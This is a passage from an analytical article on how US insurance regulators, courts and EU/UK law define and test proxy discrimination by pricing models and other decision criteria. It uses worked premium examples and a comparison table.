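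If a state enacted NCOIL's definition, it would also govern the state's other regulatory material and guidance. The commissioners' phrase would then cover only intentional proxies in that state, while another state could apply it to unintentional ones.

The commissioners' handbook for examiners is more practical. The 2017 edition, as quoted by Prince and Schwarcz, tells examiners to look for "an obvious proxy for some prohibited characteristic". They should then ask whether the factor is demonstrably related to the risk of loss and does not duplicate another factor. This can catch a crude proxy, but the address in case A would pass because claims are higher in the district.

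### Colorado: correlation, outcome and a test still in draft

At the NCOIL meeting, Breslin complained that a new Colorado bill used the term "proxy discrimination" without defining it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021), which became law that July, does not use the term at all. Nor does its definition of unfair discrimination mention intent. The definition covers external data, and models that use such data, if three things are true:

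- The data or models "have a correlation to" race, sex, disability or another listed trait.
- Their use results in "a disproportionately negative outcome" for the group.
- That outcome goes beyond "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which covers losses and underwriting costs.

The first two conditions resemble the correlation-plus-influence test but also require harm to the group. The third is harder to interpret. In case A the insurer charges £60 more in the district, where claims are £60 higher only because more members of the protected group live there. If a "reasonable correlation" is any real correlation with claims, this surcharge is lawful, and only a larger one, such as £90, would be unlawful. If a correlation that depends entirely on group membership is not reasonable, the £60 surcharge is unlawful too. In case B the £60 surcharge is lawful on either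 reading.

The Act also defines external data broadly, to include credit scores, locations, shopping habits, education and occupation. It covers marketing and claims handling, which Birnbaum had complained that NCOIL's definition would miss. But it exempts most commercial insurance and does not require insurers to ask customers about their race.

The Colorado Division of Insurance then had to say how insurers should test their models. On 27 September 2023 it released a draft rule for life insurers, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers*, 2023). The draft would require insurers to infer each applicant's race from name and address, then compare approval rates and premiums between groups. Insurers could account for the type and size of the policy, age, gender and tobacco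 use.

If an insurer found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or premiums for a group at least 5% above the average for all policies, it would have to run the with-and-without test. If it found neither, it could stop there. If adding race changed the weight on any external variable, that variable would count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft, and the insurer would have to remedy it.

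Huang and Hooker point out that these steps correspond to two separate criteria, neither of which the regulator names. Comparing premiums concerns whether people of similar risk pay equal prices, while comparing weights concerns proxy discrimination.

The draft therefore comes closer than the Act to testing why a feature is useful, but it uses prices rather than claims. Suppose the prices in cases A and B were life insurance premiums and the address counted as external data. The protected group pays £168 on average, 12% more than the overall average of £150, so both insurers would have to compare weights. But the address already explains every price, so its weight would stay at £60 and both insurers would pass.

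The draft could also fail harmless variables, because it sets no minimum for the difference in weights. Two regressions on real data will almost never give identical weights. Errors in the inferred race could change the weights, and so could a pricing formula too complex for a linear regression to fit.

| Rule or proposal | Intent required? | Case A: claims depend only on the group | Case B: claims depend only on the address |
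|---|---|---|---|
| NCOIL's model law | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |
| Prince's definition | No | Proxy discrimination | Not proxy discrimination |
| Birnbaum's definition, as he explained it | No | Proxy discrimination | Not proxy discrimination |
| Colorado's Act | No | Depends on "reasonable correlation" | Lawful |
| Colorado's 2023 draft | No | Passes | Passes |

The Act is in force, but ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the regulator had still not adopted any testing standards under it. Until it does, life, car and health insurers that use external data do not have to describe such testing in their annual reports.

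### New York: explain the disparity

New York has relied on guidance about its existing insurance law. In a 2019 letter to life insurers, the state's Department of Financial Services warned that a variable could raise problems of unfair discrimination if it had "no demonstrable causal link" to mortality. Prince and Schwarcz treat the warning as a requirement of causality.

The department's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, covers AI and external data in underwriting and pricing more generally. Under the letter, an insurer should first check whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated people in a protected class. If it does, the insurer should ask whether the effect has a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then look for a less discriminatory alternative. The insurer's intent is irrelevant. These steps follow disparate impact law,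 which state insurance law has generally not recognised.

The first step cannot distinguish case A from case B, because the prices are the same in both. The second step could, if the department required more than a correlation with claims, as Grimmelmann and Westreich's fictional court did. Xin and colleagues note that the circular, like Colorado's draft, provides for using inferred race, so both are open to the distortions they found in North Carolina.

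### Banning proxies or approving factors

GINA, the genetic non-discrimination law, names forbidden proxies, such as family history. It also restricts collection of this information by employers and health insurers. Prince and Schwarcz give it some credit. A review of its first ten years found no claim that an employer had acted on a genetic test result, and much of the litigation concerned family history or privacy. They still object that an algorithm can use a different proxy that the law doesn't list.

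Prince and Schwarcz make five proposals of their own. The first would reverse the default by letting firms use only features that lawmakers or regulators had approved. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, works this way. Insurers subject to it may vary premiums by only four factors: the number of people insured, where they live, their age and whether they smoke. Prince and Schwarcz say that the first two predict costs for reasons unrelated to health. Age and smoking stand in for health, but Congress allowed them deliberately. Insurers can't use gym membership, eating habits or medical debt, and nobody had to identify these as proxies to exclude them.

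California's Proposition 103 applies a looser version to car insurance. It names driving record, mileage and years of driving experience as factors insurers can use. The state's insurance commissioner can add others that "have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss", and has added type of vehicle, driver training and marital status. Prince and Schwarcz see this as a chance for regulators to make insurers show that a new factor predicts claims for reasons unrelated to race or income. The quoted standard does not require this, though, and the address in case A would meet it. How well an approved list works therefore depends on how carefully regulators vet each factor.

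Such lists also make most of an insurer's data useless for pricing, and firms look for other ways to sort customers. Some health insurers responded to the Affordable Care Act by designing benefits to put off sick people or by aiming their marketing at healthy ones. Prince and Schwarcz mention an insurer that used a square-dancing event to attract fit older customers. They also note that the Act and Proposition 103 both govern insurance that lawmakers intended to be mandatory, which makes it harder for low-risk customers to leave. They doubt that the public would accept such strict limits in other areas, such as lending.

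### More data, disclosure and causal explanations

The second proposal, by contrast, is to give the algorithm more data. Many US states stop employers from asking about criminal records at the start of an application. An employer who wants to avoid hiring people with criminal records might then assume that Black applicants are more likely to have one. Access to the records would remove that reason for using race, or a proxy for it. But Prince and Schwarcz concede that extra data could also help an algorithm identify race more accurately and use it to predict convictions. The extra data would probably make proxies for genes more accurate too, and everyone would lose some privacy.

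Under the third proposal, firms would disclose how their algorithms affect protected groups. US mortgage lenders already report applicants' race, sex and income alongside their lending decisions, and researchers have used these reports to find evidence of redlining. Such disclosure reveals disparate impact but doesn't show whether proxying caused it, so cases A and B would look the same. It can still help investigators decide where to look. Prince and Schwarcz imagine two similar employers, only one of which pays for its staff's health insurance. If that employer also hired far fewer people who had taken genetic tests, there would be strong reason to suspect its algorithm of proxy discrimination, because the employer would save money by avoiding people at genetic risk.

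The fourth proposal would require Pope and Sydnor's correction, which removes the predictive power a proxy gets from its correlation with a protected trait. Prince and Schwarcz worry that a firm that measured how well race predicted costs might be tempted to use race deliberately. They also worry that a law requiring firms to put race into their models could face a constitutional challenge, even though its purpose was to stop race from affecting prices.

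Under the last proposal, firms would give a plausible causal explanation for only the features that matter most, since some models use 70,000 variables and explaining them all would be impractical. Prince and Schwarcz's example is a life insurer that analyses photographs of applicants' faces. Stained teeth suggest smoking and baggy eyes suggest lack of sleep, both of which could shorten a life. Nobody could explain the relevance of skin colour or hairstyle this way without referring to race.

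They go too far, however, when they write that a variable with a causal link to the outcome "cannot be acting as a proxy". In case C, living in the district adds £30 to claims, but the surcharge is £60 because the address also indicates group membership. The insurer could truthfully cite a causal link, but half of the surcharge would still come from using the address as a proxy.

Prince and Schwarcz regard the first two proposals as mutually exclusive. Either could be combined with any of the other three, and disclosure would probably achieve little unless combined with another proposal. For example, a causal test could focus on the variables that the disclosed data linked to a protected group.

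### Proxies after *Students for Fair Admissions*

Outside insurance, the US federal government has been moving from tests based on outcomes to tests based on intent. In December 2025, after that year's executive order on disparate impact, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its race discrimination rules for organisations that receive its funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had proposed in November 2025 to end disparate impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but to keep liability for lenders that deliberately use neutral criteria as proxies. The proposed rule would still prohibit redlining by a bank, but would not cover a bank whose algorithm found a proxy unaided.

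A test of intent can also rule out proxies that an institution adopts to help a minority. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, but Chief Justice Roberts warned them not to use essays to restore race-conscious admissions, because "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". The Court did not decide whether a university may favour applicants from poor families or neighbourhoods partly because this will admit more Black and Latino students.

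The Attorney General's memorandum of July 2025, which is non-binding guidance, treats such a preference as an unlawful proxy if the institution chose it because it correlates with race. This test requires both induced use and intent. Suppose two universities give the same preference to applicants from poor districts, one to reduce the effects of poverty and the other to change its racial mix. Under the memorandum, only the second would be using an unlawful proxy. Fagan's proposal to compare decision tools by their total proxy power would treat the two universities alike.

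A federal appeals court required more than the memorandum does. In 2020 the school board of Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped the entrance exam for a selective high school and reserved places for the best pupils from each middle school. The share of offers going to Asian American applicants fell from about 73% to 54%. The court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. The appeals court found no discriminatory intent, and it found no disparate impact because Asian Americans' share of the offers still exceeded their share of the applications. It would have found a large impact if it had compared the offers with the previous year's. Any definition of proxy discrimination that requires disparate impact, including Prince and Schwarcz's, needs a baseline for measuring that impact.

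### Europe: proxies that cannot be separated from the attribute

European Union law also has two main theories of discrimination. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact, and a firm can defend it with a proportionate justification. Direct discrimination resembles disparate treatment, but it does not require intent, and a firm generally cannot justify it. The court in Test-Achats could therefore rule against pricing by sex even though sex helps predict claims.

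Weerts and colleagues argue in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that an algorithm can discriminate directly without using a protected attribute. To do so, it must use a criterion "inextricably linked" to the attribute, and this must lead to someone being treated less favourably. The standard example of such a link is between pregnancy and sex. In a country that bans same-sex marriage, a credit model that favoured married applicants would discriminate directly by sexual orientation.

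UK judges have defined the link more precisely, asking for "exact correspondence". In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 therefore had to pay when women of the same age did not. The rule did not affect most men, but everyone it disadvantaged was a man, which was enough to meet this test.

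The link therefore needs to be perfect in only one direction. Pregnancy reveals a person's sex even though many women are not pregnant. Datta and colleagues' two-sided measure would give pregnancy a low score, as it did the individual lockers at the gym. The example of the 200 policyholders fails the UK test because twenty people outside the protected group also live in the district and pay the surcharge. In both case A and case B, the address could therefore support at most a claim of indirect discrimination.

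The EU's top court has been somewhat more flexible. It held that a ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs at work is not direct discrimination by religion, since anyone may hold a belief. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs can be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. Such a ban would also apply to an employee with a large political badge, so it does not correspond exactly to religion. The court refused to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin.

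Weerts and colleagues find a common question in the case law, namely whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the protected attribute. They conclude that direct discrimination needs a deterministic link between the criterion and the attribute, while a statistical link is enough for indirect discrimination. No court has stated this explicitly, and Weerts and colleagues describe the case law as intuitive and sometimes inconsistent.

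The second condition, use, requires that the criterion significantly influenced the result, though it need not be the main cause. In the UK case *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. The employee argued that she would not have been dismissed if she had been a man. The tribunal held that she was dismissed because the relationship broke down, and that her sex was only part of the background.

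Neither condition concerns why the criterion is useful, so this test can cover cases that Prince and Schwarcz's does not. An employer who rejects pregnant applicants to avoid paying for their leave commits direct sex discrimination in EU law. Pregnancy is useful to him because of its cost, not because it reveals sex, and he would save the same money if every applicant were a woman. Prince and Schwarcz's test can also cover cases that this one does not. Membership of the Facebook group for BRCA testing could be a proxy in their sense, but it does not correspond exactly to genetic risk, since four out of five members in the invented figures had no variant.

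Weerts and colleagues looked for such links in the Adult data set, the US census records in which Datta and colleagues had found relationship status to be a proxy for gender. On a scale from 0 to 1, relationship status had an association of only 0.27 with sex, because many people were unmarried or living with relatives. But all but one of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands were men, and all but three of the 2,331 wives were women, so a court would almost certainly find an inextricable link. All 23 people born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept that link, because the number is small and because of the earlier ruling on country of birth.

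Several neutral features can also form such a link together. For example, if a boys' school began to admit girls in a certain year, having attended it reveals a person's sex only when combined with being above a certain age. A model could combine many more features, and the courts have not yet decided how complicated a combination they will accept.
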